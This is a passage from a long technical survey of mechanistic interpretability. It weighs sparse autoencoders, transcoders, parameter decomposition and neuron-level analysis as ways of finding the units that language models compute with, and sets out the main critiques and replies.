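The best probe for truth must be unaffected by formality, so it points at right angles to the formality direction, along (0.71, −0.71), and reads 0.71t whatever the value of s. But the network adds truth along (1, 0), 45 degrees away from the probe. *StefanHex's Shortform* therefore warns researchers not to expect ordinary trained probes to give them a feature's own direction. In this simple case, where truth and formality are uncorrelated, subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones does give the truth direction, (1, 0).

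SAEs rely on sparsity to identify particular axes. If two features are rarely active together, most activations lie along one of two lines, and only those two axes describe nearly every activation with a single number. If the two features' strengths formed a round cloud instead, any other pair of axes in the plane would do equally well. Sparsity therefore distinguishes axes by how the activations are distributed, but later layers may use some other axis or not use the plane at all.

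*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) gives an example of information that the network does not seem to use. The study divided SAE latents in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, into those that tracked the model's uncertainty, those that tracked wrong answers, and those that tracked both. Suppressing the uncertainty latents severely reduced accuracy. Most latents that tracked only wrong answers made almost no difference when suppressed, although they reliably behaved differently when the model was wrong.

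Three latents that tracked both could predict fairly well whether an answer would be correct. The model could raise its accuracy from 62 to 81 per cent by answering only the 53 per cent of questions it seemed most likely to get right. These latents are much like the refusal researcher's three numbers, and the study also tested what latents of this kind do. Suppressing them cut the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, by 75 per cent but improved accuracy by only 1.1 per cent. They did affect the computation, but mainly by changing how confident the model was, which their success at predicting mistakes would not have shown.

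### Smith's objections and the replies

Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts that directions are a complete account of their representations. In one of Smith's examples, a network represents shapes that come in three kinds and three colours. It could use six directions, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent each input by adding its colour direction to its shape direction. A large SAE could instead learn nine latents, such as "red circle" and "blue square". The labels would be more specific, and the code would be sparser because each input would need one latent instead of two. But enlarging a dictionary in this way can make it match the network's own variables less closely, because it hides the fact that the network handles colour and shape separately.

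Another problem is that some variables may make sense only as part of a procedure. A program that repeats an operation ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Researchers often interpret latents by looking at the texts that activate them most, which would be a poor way to recognise a counter.

Smith's deepest objection is that a system can act on knowledge without having a variable for it. Smith draws on another essay by Dennett, *Styles of Mental Representation*, which distinguishes explicit from tacit representations. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. It may choose one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep, and although it must register its choice somewhere, the reasons may be spread over the whole search. Smith suggests that in language models,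 too, circuits might be more basic than features, which might only sometimes be a by-product of them. Even finding a genuine feature for Arabic text would not explain how the network recognises Arabic.

In the comments on Smith's essay, one reader suggested that existing methods could not tell whether the strong version was false or was true of features that people cannot interpret. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that did not break down into one-dimensional directions would count against the strong version. Another reader asked whether MLPs were not already such structures, since they are nonlinear. A defender can answer that a nonlinear function can still have feature strengths as its inputs and outputs, like g in the strong version. But the same reader noted that if the mechanisms can be substantially nonlinear, the hypothesis has little content.

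Smith also argued that the strong version seems to predict a set of true features on which any sufficiently large or well-tuned SAE should converge, and knew of no evidence for one, even in toy models. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, have since provided some. In their theory, larger dictionaries recover the same features as smaller ones and then add less common ones. They derived three predictions:

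- Larger SAEs share many of the features found by small ones.
- SAEs trained on different data share the features that are common in both data sets.
- Large enough SAEs recover both broad features and their narrower subtypes.

All three held for SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, trained on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. This is surprising, because other researchers have often found that different SAEs learn different features. It also eases the worry about coloured shapes, since a dictionary with latents for both "red" and "red circle" has not lost the colour. However, in this theory the order in which SAEs recover features depends on how common those features are in the training data. If SAEs were only finding regularities in the data, we would also expect different SAEs to find the same ones, starting with the most common. The result is therefore good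 evidence for stable units, but weaker evidence that the network computes with them.

Smith later reviewed the essay and concluded that it was too cautious and that its title should have said "is wrong" instead of "could be wrong". Smith now thinks that an infinite regress was probably always fatal to any version of the view that includes monosemanticity. The regress arises because, if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one can ask how the feature understands the concept.

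The regress is a problem for the claim that a labelled feature explains understanding, but it doesn't show that features are not variables. A wage variable in a payroll program gets its meaning from how the program uses it, and doesn't need to understand wages. Smith accepts that it is more defensible to claim only that directions are the network's internal format, whatever they mean, but remains sceptical of that claim. Smith now considers SAEs useful mainly for exploration and approximation, and thinks far fewer researchers hold the strong feature hypothesis than when the essay appeared.

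### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested whether latents match human concepts by trying to reproduce the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 latents per layer and succeeded in some cases. For example, one latent in layer 18 responded to words about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink.

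Other latents did not match their labels, which a language model had written from texts that activated them. A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it during a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent for Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as being about climate change, was active on almost 97 per cent of all tokens.

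Layer 18 had five latents with labels about coffee. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that fitted its label particularly well, such as "WiFi" for the latent about cafés and coffee culture. The strongest response came from the matching latent for only two of the five lists. The latent for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not respond to the word "coffee" on its own but did respond to "cup of poison".

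These results are a serious problem for monosemanticity and for any catalogue that relies on automatic labels, but a smaller one for the idea that latents are variables. The "coffin" latent responded to the letters "coff", and suppressing it removed a word that begins with them, so it may well be a real variable for a fragment of a word. Ronge and colleagues presented selected examples, not a random sample, so their study doesn't show what share of latents have these faults.

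### Circles and curves

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025) describes the kind of counterexample that Smith had in mind. Engels and colleagues looked for features that occupy several dimensions and cannot be split into simpler ones. A feature can be split if its parts vary independently or never occur together. In several language models, they found that the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles, which cannot be split in either way.

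Suppose Monday is at angle 0 on such a circle and each later day is a seventh of a turn further on. Day k then has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Rotating a day's point on the circle by m sevenths of a turn gives the day m days later. This takes both coordinates, because cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. With Monday at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so that coordinate alone cannot distinguish them. The information is in the plane, and the network may compute with it, but no single axis within the plane is special. Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they moved the activation to a different day's point on the circle, the models' answers shifted towards the correct answer for that day.

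An SAE can still describe a circle with seven latents, one for each day. It might reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the rotation would look like a table of 49 separate facts, one for each combination of a day and a number of days to add.

Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* concludes from such cases that the relations between features are probably very important to the computation. A list of labelled directions leaves these relations out. For example, if the seven days lie evenly on a circle around the origin, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, days two apart −0.22, and days three apart −0.90. A later review of the post explains why the superposition hypothesis does not account well for this pattern. Under the hypothesis, directions overlap only because there isn't enough room for all of them to be at right angles, so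 the amount of overlap should not mean anything, but it often reflects how the concepts are related.

Some features follow more complicated curves. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (*Transformer Circuits Thread*, 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, and it represents this count as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional space. Sparse dictionaries divide this curve into segments, with each latent covering a range of counts. Attention heads twist the curve to estimate how much room is left on the line. The latents accurately describe where the activation is, but the twisting is much easier to understand as an operation on the whole curve. The linear view is still partly right, because the model arranges its final estimates so that a linear boundary can separate the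 cases where it should start a new line from those where it shouldn't.

Defenders of this view can account for circles and curves by allowing features to have more than one dimension. That seems reasonable, but it gives up the claim that the network's variables are single directions and makes the hypothesis harder to test. Cases such as the days of the week show that not all features are one-dimensional. Most still could be, because nobody knows how common such cases are.

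Hewitt's experiments from November 2026 challenge two basic assumptions: that a vector's length measures only intensity, and that adding vectors combines their effects. Hewitt trained a single vector that made a language model perform four different tasks when added to its activations at four different lengths. If length measured only intensity, changing it would only strengthen or weaken the same behaviour. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced one task but whose sum produced an unrelated one. However, Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, and they may push activations into regions that ordinary text never reaches. The experiments show that networks can respond to a direction in very nonlinear ways, but not that they usually do. Hewitt acknowledges that linear probes and adding vectors often work well, and objects mainly to treating linearity as a safe assumption.

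### What SAEs leave out

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and the error can be large. Templeton and colleagues reported that their SAEs left up to 35 per cent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error, so the error isn't all random noise.

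To find out whether the missing part matters, researchers run the network on the reconstruction and measure its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Many papers report the result as "loss recovered":

1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_ablated − L_model)

Here L_model is the loss of the normal model, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_ablated is the loss when zeros replace the whole activation. L_ablated is usually very high because the model can then do little more than guess, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens gives a loss of 11.5, compared with perhaps 2 for a good model.

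A better comparison is with the compute needed to train a model to the same loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 how loss falls as training compute increases. In their formula, loss approaches a floor of 1.69, and a tenfold increase in compute, optimally used, reduces the distance from that floor by about 30 per cent. Small differences in loss therefore correspond to large differences in compute. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical model with a loss of 2.

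| Loss with the SAE inserted | Loss recovered | Training compute for an ordinary model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | The full amount |
| 2.13 | 98.6% | One tenth |
| 2.32 | 96.6% | One hundredth |
| 2.59 | 93.8% | One thousandth |

An SAE can thus recover more than 98 per cent of the loss while undoing the benefit of nine tenths of the training compute. Something close to this happened when Gao and colleagues (2024) inserted a single SAE into GPT-4. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites their finding that the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute. Describing the whole computation in terms of latents requires SAEs at many layers, and their errors can accumulate.

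*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that the damage can be reduced by making small adjustments to the language model, rather than improving the SAE, so that the model works better with the reconstruction. This closed between 30 and 55 per cent of the gap in loss. According to a summary by IAIFI, a US research institute, the method changed at most 3 per cent of the parameters, needed only 15 million tokens of text, and worked on models with up to 27 billion parameters. It could be useful to anyone who wants a model that runs on interpretable latents. But the improvement comes from changing the network to suit the SAE, so it does not show that the SAE captured more of the original network.

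The gap in loss is strong evidence that existing dictionaries are incomplete. It is weaker evidence against any particular latent, since an incomplete dictionary can still contain some of the network's own variables. The gap also doesn't show what is missing. A supporter of the strong version can argue that the error consists of rare features that a larger dictionary would find, while a critic can argue that it contains structure that no list of directions would capture.

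## The view that structure lies in the computation and not in the activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructed every activation perfectly could still have the wrong dictionary. An activation is the output of one step in a computation and the input to the next, and many different steps could produce or use the same values. Some researchers therefore think interpretability should compress the steps themselves. They expect methods that study each layer's activations in isolation to miss much of what the network does.

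### Features of the activations and features of the model

Researchers who hold this view distinguish features of the activations, which are the units that give the shortest description of a layer's activations, from features of the model, which are the units that the network's own computation uses. One could look for features of the model by drawing a graph of the whole network, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps compute another, and choosing the features that make the graph simplest. There are several reasons to think the two kinds of feature will differ.

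The data may contain regularities that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network adds two numbers, x and y, and y happens to equal x² in all the data. The inputs then lie on a curve, so x alone is enough to describe each one, including in new data of the same kind. But the network would still output 7 given x = 2 and y = 5, an input that this description can't represent. Defenders of SAEs reply that researchers can account for each latent's effect on the output, for example by training the dictionary to preserve the output as well as the activations. That would help with regularities that don't affect the output, but it wouldn't help here unless the researchers also tried inputs off the curve, because x + x² is the right answer for every input on it.

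Even when a network uses a curve, it may divide the curve differently from the SAE. Suppose an SAE covers a curve with 500 evenly spaced latents, while the network uses only 100 directions and packs 60 of them into one tenth of the curve, where its later calculations need precision. The SAE is then too coarse in that tenth, with 50 latents for the network's 60 directions, and too fine in the rest, with 450 latents for 40 directions. Nothing in the activations shows where precision matters. The reply is that researchers benefit from seeing a computation at more than one level of detail, and can work out from later layers how the network groups the segments.

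SAEs can also hide how a network combines features. In Smith's example of coloured shapes, a large dictionary replaced separate colours and shapes with combinations such as "red circle". With two colours and two shapes, both options need four latents, but the combinations need only one active latent per input instead of two, so a sparsity penalty of any strength favours them. Defenders can point out that the information is recoverable in this case. If the network adds a colour direction to a shape direction, subtracting the average direction of the two blue latents from that of the two red latents gives the difference between the network's red and blue directions. But a researcher has to know to group the latents by colour.

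The last problem comes from the way networks approximate functions. Suppose an MLP with ten neurons approximates x² with a weighted sum of ten simple bent lines. The next layer uses only that sum, which corresponds to one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron activations. The activations also vary along other directions, which are by-products of the approximation. Nothing in an SAE's training favors the direction that matters, because only the matrix that multiplies the activations distinguishes it from the others.

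With a single function, a researcher could just look at that matrix. This is much harder if an MLP with 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions and uses ten neurons for each. Every neuron then contributes to 20 functions on average, and the by-products of different functions overlap. Many latents might seem related to a particular task without matching anything the next layer uses. Defenders reply that the latents for x² would still be active when the network needs x², and that a method that examines the next step could find the sum. They doubt that by-products overwhelm real dictionaries, but consider it an open empirical question.

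Most of these replies rely on later layers to make sense of the latents. The critics object that one could defend raw neuron activations in the same way. These contain everything that the MLP's hidden layer represents, with no reconstruction error, and combining them correctly with the help of later layers would recover the right features. The critics consider finding those combinations to be the whole task. Defenders answer that people at least understand the concept "red square", and say they would value knowing which concepts a model represents even without knowing how it arranges them. That knowledge might be enough for monitoring a model, but defenders who argue this way give up the claim that latents are the network's own variables.

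### The model that draws animals

A thought experiment shows how much the two kinds of feature could differ. Suppose a network draws any animal a user names. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the next thirty layers turn those numbers into shapes. The second half of the network only does geometry with the fifty numbers and never uses the concept of a giraffe, even when it draws one.

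A researcher trains a large SAE on activations from the second half. The fifty attributes would make a poor sparse code, because almost every animal has some size, some fur and some tail. A code with one latent per animal is much sparser, so the dictionary will probably contain "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". The researcher might conclude that the network had packed a thousand animals into a small space through superposition. The labels would be accurate and would predict what the network was about to draw.

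A catalogue of animals would not explain how the network draws. Someone could make the network draw a unicorn by setting the values of its fifty attributes by hand, even if the training data contained no unicorns and the first half of the network could never produce those values. This ability follows from the fifty attributes but could not be predicted from the catalogue.

Defenders of SAEs reply that language models are different because they perform a huge number of tasks, but only a few at a time. For example, the height of an animal is irrelevant while the model is translating Latin. Attributes that are always in use within one task are therefore rare across all the data, so a sparse code can represent them. An SAE also has a limited number of latents to share among the tasks, so using 50 for the attributes of animals may work better than using 1,000 for the animals themselves.

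This makes the failure less likely in a language model, but only if the dictionary is small enough. Researchers choose its size, and a larger dictionary has more room for latents that represent individual animals. From the latents alone, researchers would also struggle to tell whether a "giraffe" latent was a unit the network itself uses or a convenient label for a particular combination of attributes.

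### Transcoders and replacement models

One way to respond is to train the sparse network on a computation instead of a set of activations. Whereas an SAE rebuilds the activation it reads, a transcoder reads an MLP's input, h′, and predicts its output:

z = σ(Uh′ + b),  MLP(h′) ≈ Dz + c

Each latent now reads one thing and writes another, so it is a hypothesis about a step in the computation. Researchers can also trace how one latent affects another without approximating the MLP in between.

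Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads from one layer but can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ, the prediction is

MLP_ℓ ≈ D₁→ℓ z₁ + D₂→ℓ z₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ zℓ

where zₖ lists the latents that read from layer k, and Dₖ→ℓ holds the directions they write at layer ℓ. Putting these predictions in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model, a proxy model made largely of interpretable parts.

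For an 18-layer language model, the largest transcoder had 10 million latents, of which 88 were active for an average token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. Although the researchers had excluded the easiest prompts, on which the original was at least 80 per cent confident, the replacement is still a rough proxy. Small errors in early layers also give later layers unfamiliar inputs, which makes their errors worse.

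To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a local replacement model, which matches the original model exactly because error terms add back whatever the transcoder misses. It also copies the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others.

The missing parts sometimes include the most interesting step. When the researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not find where the refusal began. Holding attention patterns fixed causes a different gap. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally", a model can complete a later "Aunt" with "Sally" by looking for what followed the earlier "Aunt". The traced graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the search.

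Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism, so they changed latents and compared the effects with their graphs' predictions. For pairs of latents, the predicted influence and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made equivalent changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to the next step but much less reliable over many steps.

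### Matching the output by a different mechanism

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) gives a simple case in which a transcoder goes wrong. The original is a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Since ReLU sets negative values to zero, only one of the two terms is active at a time. A transcoder trained on sparse random inputs learns these two terms as separate latents for each number. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. When p made up only 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that responded specifically to p and produced p as its output.

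The original layer treats p like any other input. The transcoder needs three active latents to handle p without a special latent, but only one with it, so memorising p lowers the sparsity penalty. Olah found that these special latents appeared when repetition and the sparsity penalty were jointly strong enough. The transcoder then gives the right output for p through a mechanism that the layer does not have.

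The original layer and the special latent respond differently to small changes in the input. Suppose the special latent contributes p · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which equals p when the input is p. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, only the first of the original layer's three outputs falls to 0.9, but the special latent's contribution to all three outputs falls to 0.9. This difference appears in the Jacobian, a table of how much each output responds to each input.

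Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians. This removed the memorising latent, although some of the other latents remained slightly distorted. However, a transcoder might still imitate the right Jacobian with latents that have large weights but are barely active. In a network with superposition, the original network's Jacobian also contains interference between features, so researchers would not want to match it perfectly. Olah presents the work as preliminary, and it is better evidence that the problem exists than that the penalty would solve it in a language model.

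An ordinary transcoder can misrepresent the network's computation only within one layer, because it has to reproduce the network's real activations after each layer. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after each operation, which would probably force them to use the same method. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint because a latent that reads from an early layer can write directly to a later one.

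Suppose a network's first layer computes "A and B", and its second layer combines the result with C to compute "A and B and C". A faithful description has one latent for each step, and both are active when all three inputs are on. A cross-layer transcoder could instead use two latents in the first layer. One detects A, B and C together and writes the output of both layers. The other detects A and B without C and writes only the first layer's output. At most one of these latents is active at a time, so the description is sparser, and it is still correct for every on-or-off input. But it shows the final output coming directly from A, B and C, while the network computes it by combining the result of "A and B" with C.

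*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of error in a toy network that computes logical functions. The cross-layer transcoder rewrote a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which common sparsity penalties encouraged. There is also preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes produce sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. At least one of those accounts must be misleading about the steps, though the disagreement doesn't show which is right.

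Olah considers describing the wrong mechanism a more serious error than a lack of simplicity. If a transcoder describes a smooth curve with many separate latents, the description may be true but tedious to read. A description of the wrong mechanism can lead researchers to expect the wrong behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, even if it is easy to read.

### Taking the weights apart

The other response is to compress the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed treating all of a network's weights as one long vector, θ, and splitting it into components of the same length:

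θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component is a candidate mechanism. A network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, and a single component could contain all of them. The researchers make three demands:

- The components must add up to the original weights.
- The network should need as few of them as possible to process any one input.
- Each component should be as simple as possible.

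Braun and colleagues call the first demand faithfulness, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the components match the network's steps, since the same weights can be written as a sum in endless ways. The other two demands must rule out most of these sums. The demand for simplicity stops the whole network from counting as one component, and the demand for few components per input stops unrelated mechanisms from being lumped together. Their method based on these demands, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimates each component's importance from gradients, then trains the most important components to reproduce the network's output without the others. It measures simplicity by approximating the rank of a component's matrices, which is the number of independent directions they act on.

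The method was tested on toy networks whose mechanisms were thought to be known. One network compressed five features into two dimensions and then recovered them. Each feature used its own column of the weight matrix, so the correct number of components was five. Standard matrix factorisation could find at most two, because the matrix has rank two. The method found all five, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, though the components were about 11 per cent too short. In another network, 50 neurons computed 100 functions, and the method found a component for each function. It did the same, less cleanly, when the neurons were divided between two layers.

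The method was expensive, because every component was as large as the network, and it worked only with carefully chosen settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with small pieces. They write each weight matrix as

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

where each piece reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. Researchers can later group the pieces into larger components.

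A small auxiliary network predicts how important each piece is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a piece has importance g, training multiplies it by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from none to full. The output should stay the same throughout, and a separate penalty pushes the importance values towards zero.

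Random strengths make this a stricter test than deleting all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose one piece raises an output by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so both could seem unimportant under the simpler test. The random test shows that both matter, because deleting only one changes the output by 5.

The new method recovered the five columns almost exactly, including their lengths. It also corrected an earlier result for the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. The older method had split the matrix that writes the MLP's output into about 100 components, one per function, which would have looked convincing on its own. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this matrix acts as a single block, and they blamed the earlier split on a badly chosen setting for the number of active components. They had not been sure beforehand which answer was right,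 even for such a small network.

### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the approach to a small four-layer language model. Its method uses random strengths for the unimportant pieces, but also searches for the strengths that damage the output most and trains the decomposition to withstand them. On average, about 205 pieces are important for each token.

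The result avoids one of the main problems with dictionaries. The number of pieces in use hardly changed when up to eight times as many were allowed, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in step with dictionary size. The pieces can also span more than one of the model's built-in parts. In the second layer, a pair of pieces works across several attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) to direct attention to recent tokens. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same matrix made little difference.

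How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which ones the researchers keep. The table gives the model's loss in each case and the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
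| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last two rows give the short descriptions. Their losses are not far above the original model's, but the original model reached the same losses after about a tenth of its training. The figure for a single SAE in GPT-4 was similar, at 10 per cent, and here the researchers replaced the matrices in every layer, so the result is still respectable. The comparison is loose, though, because the models are very different. The decomposition also balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders did when each method used its usual training objective, but not when the objectives matched.

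Searching for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces is a harder test. The model's output probabilities diverged from the original's by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and by 40 after 320 steps, where 0 means no change. Some of these combinations therefore have a large effect on the output, so the importance values do not fully describe what the network uses.

The researchers rewrote the output direction of one piece of the model by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o", and it usually did. This is good evidence that they understood what the piece did, but they had picked an unusually easy case. A conventional adjustment trained on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

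Descriptions based on weights can also be unfaithful. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* examines circuits that researchers obtained by switching off parts of models with few non-zero weights. It presents evidence that this method can produce neat circuits that were not really in the original model, and cites earlier work in which similar methods performed well on vision tasks even with random weights.

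Researchers also still need data. A classifier's weights may show exactly how it separates class A from class B, but not whether this is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. Parameter decomposition also estimates importance from a sample of inputs, so it could miss a mechanism that none of those inputs activates.

### What counts as simple

A critic can object that this approach only replaces one arbitrary choice with another. SAEs assume that a good description of activations is sparse, and parameter decomposition assumes that a good mechanism is simple by some chosen measure. Rank is a questionable measure because it depends on how engineers divided the network into layers. Braun and colleagues note that a computation spread over several layers may have a higher total rank than essentially the same computation in one layer, so their method may struggle more to find the spread-out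 version. They would prefer a measure that ignores layers, but do not have one.

Low rank can also conceal complexity. In some decompositions, single pieces took part in two unrelated computations, one when their input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore adds a penalty for pieces that the model uses often. Ignoring a constant factor, a piece that is fully important for n tokens costs

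n log₂(1 + n)

A piece used on 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970 to the penalty, while two pieces, each used on a different 500 tokens, add about 8,970 in total. The penalty therefore favours splitting a piece that does two jobs. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty is a proxy. They want a short description of the computation, but they minimise the description length of the weights it uses, and they have no general measure of how simple a computation is.

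Proponents of parameter decomposition mainly argue that it makes fewer assumptions than its rivals. A transcoder replaces part of the network with a wider network of a different design, which may be able to do things the original could not. Every combination of weight components is a possible setting of the original network's weights, so researchers do not have to guess the form of the computation in advance.

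The test with partly removed pieces also rules out some descriptions that might meet the three demands. For example, someone could invent a separate component for each training input that produces the right output for that input only, then add one last component so that they all sum to the original weights. Each input would need only one component, but this description would be a lookup table, invented without looking inside the network. It fails the test because the other components interfere with the output when they are partly switched on.

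This is a good answer to the objection that any decomposition would do, but it leaves open how strict the test should be. If the test is too lenient, explanations of single inputs may not combine into an explanation of the whole network. A sensible decomposition can fail a test that is too strict, because some rare combination of unused pieces produces noise. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests requiring only enough robustness for the changes that researchers realistically want to make.

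The choice of settings can still alter the parts that researchers find. When Bushnaq and colleagues made the penalty on importance too strong, their method also split the toy network's output matrix into roughly one piece per function. The pieces no longer reproduced the network's output well, which was a sign of the problem. This sign is harder to interpret in a language model, where even the best decomposition so far reproduces the output imperfectly.

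## The view that neurons are already the units of computation

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), transcoders and parameter decomposition all divide a network into new parts, and researchers then have to show that the network uses those parts. They don't have to show this for neurons, because every MLP is designed to compute its output through its neurons. But researchers often could not work out what a single neuron did, so most of them stopped studying neurons. In 2025 and 2026, several groups studied neurons again and found them much easier to understand than researchers had thought.

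### The axes that the nonlinearity picks out

An MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons receive the values 1 and −1, ReLU keeps the 1 and sets the −1 to zero, which gives (1, 0). Along axes turned by 45 degrees, the same two values become (1.41, 0). ReLU applied along these axes changes nothing, and turning the axes back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Unlike matrix multiplication, which can be done along any axes, ReLU has to be applied along the neurons' own.

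Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an architecture with a privileged basis encourages features to align with it, though it does not force them to. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nonlinearities concentrate meaning in single neurons only to some extent.

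What a neuron does to the rest of the network is also simple. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is the matching column of the MLP's output matrix, W₂, then

MLP(h) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ + b₂

Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The formula looks like an SAE's reconstruction, but it is exact, so there is no error to account for.

Many recent models use gated neurons, whose activation is a product:

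a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

SiLU is a smooth approximation of ReLU. When the gate, g·h, is well below zero, the neuron is nearly off. When g·h is positive, the sign of u·h determines whether the neuron adds a positive multiple of w or of −w. Researchers call the positive and negative ranges the neuron's poles, and the two poles can do different things.

A network could still rely on superposition and use its neurons only in combination. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like this in the residual stream but not in the MLPs. The residual stream needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons across 32 layers write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. Linsefors adds that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. The most direct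 evidence is that parameter decomposition of a small language model found fewer MLP pieces in use than there are MLP neurons. The decomposition reproduces the model imperfectly, so this count supports Linsefors's expectation but does not prove it.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Problems with this view first appeared in image classifiers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* describes a neuron in one such network, ResNet50, that responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Barez and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron more strictly. It must respond strongly to inputs that involve two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must affect the behaviour associated with both. Showing the network pictures can establish that the lipstick neuron meets the first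 condition, but testing the second requires changing the neuron's activation.

Neurons in language models looked less interpretable. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a rater scored neurons in a one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year used one language model to explain the neurons of another and found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

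Shone and Dunlap give two more reasons researchers moved on. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to relate, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. They also cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the data set used to study it.

How many concepts a neuron appears to represent depends partly on how one defines the concepts. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) illustrates this with two small networks whose weights the researchers set by hand. One, which they call monosemantic, has neurons that respond to x > 0, x < 0, y > 0 and y < 0. The other, which they call polysemantic, has neurons that respond to mixtures of x and y. The labels would have swapped if the researchers had described the inputs along axes rotated by 45 degrees.

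### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Nick Cammarata helped make the original case against treating neurons as the units of computation while he was at OpenAI. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he withdrew much of that case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis. The essay begins with InceptionV1, the image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied most.

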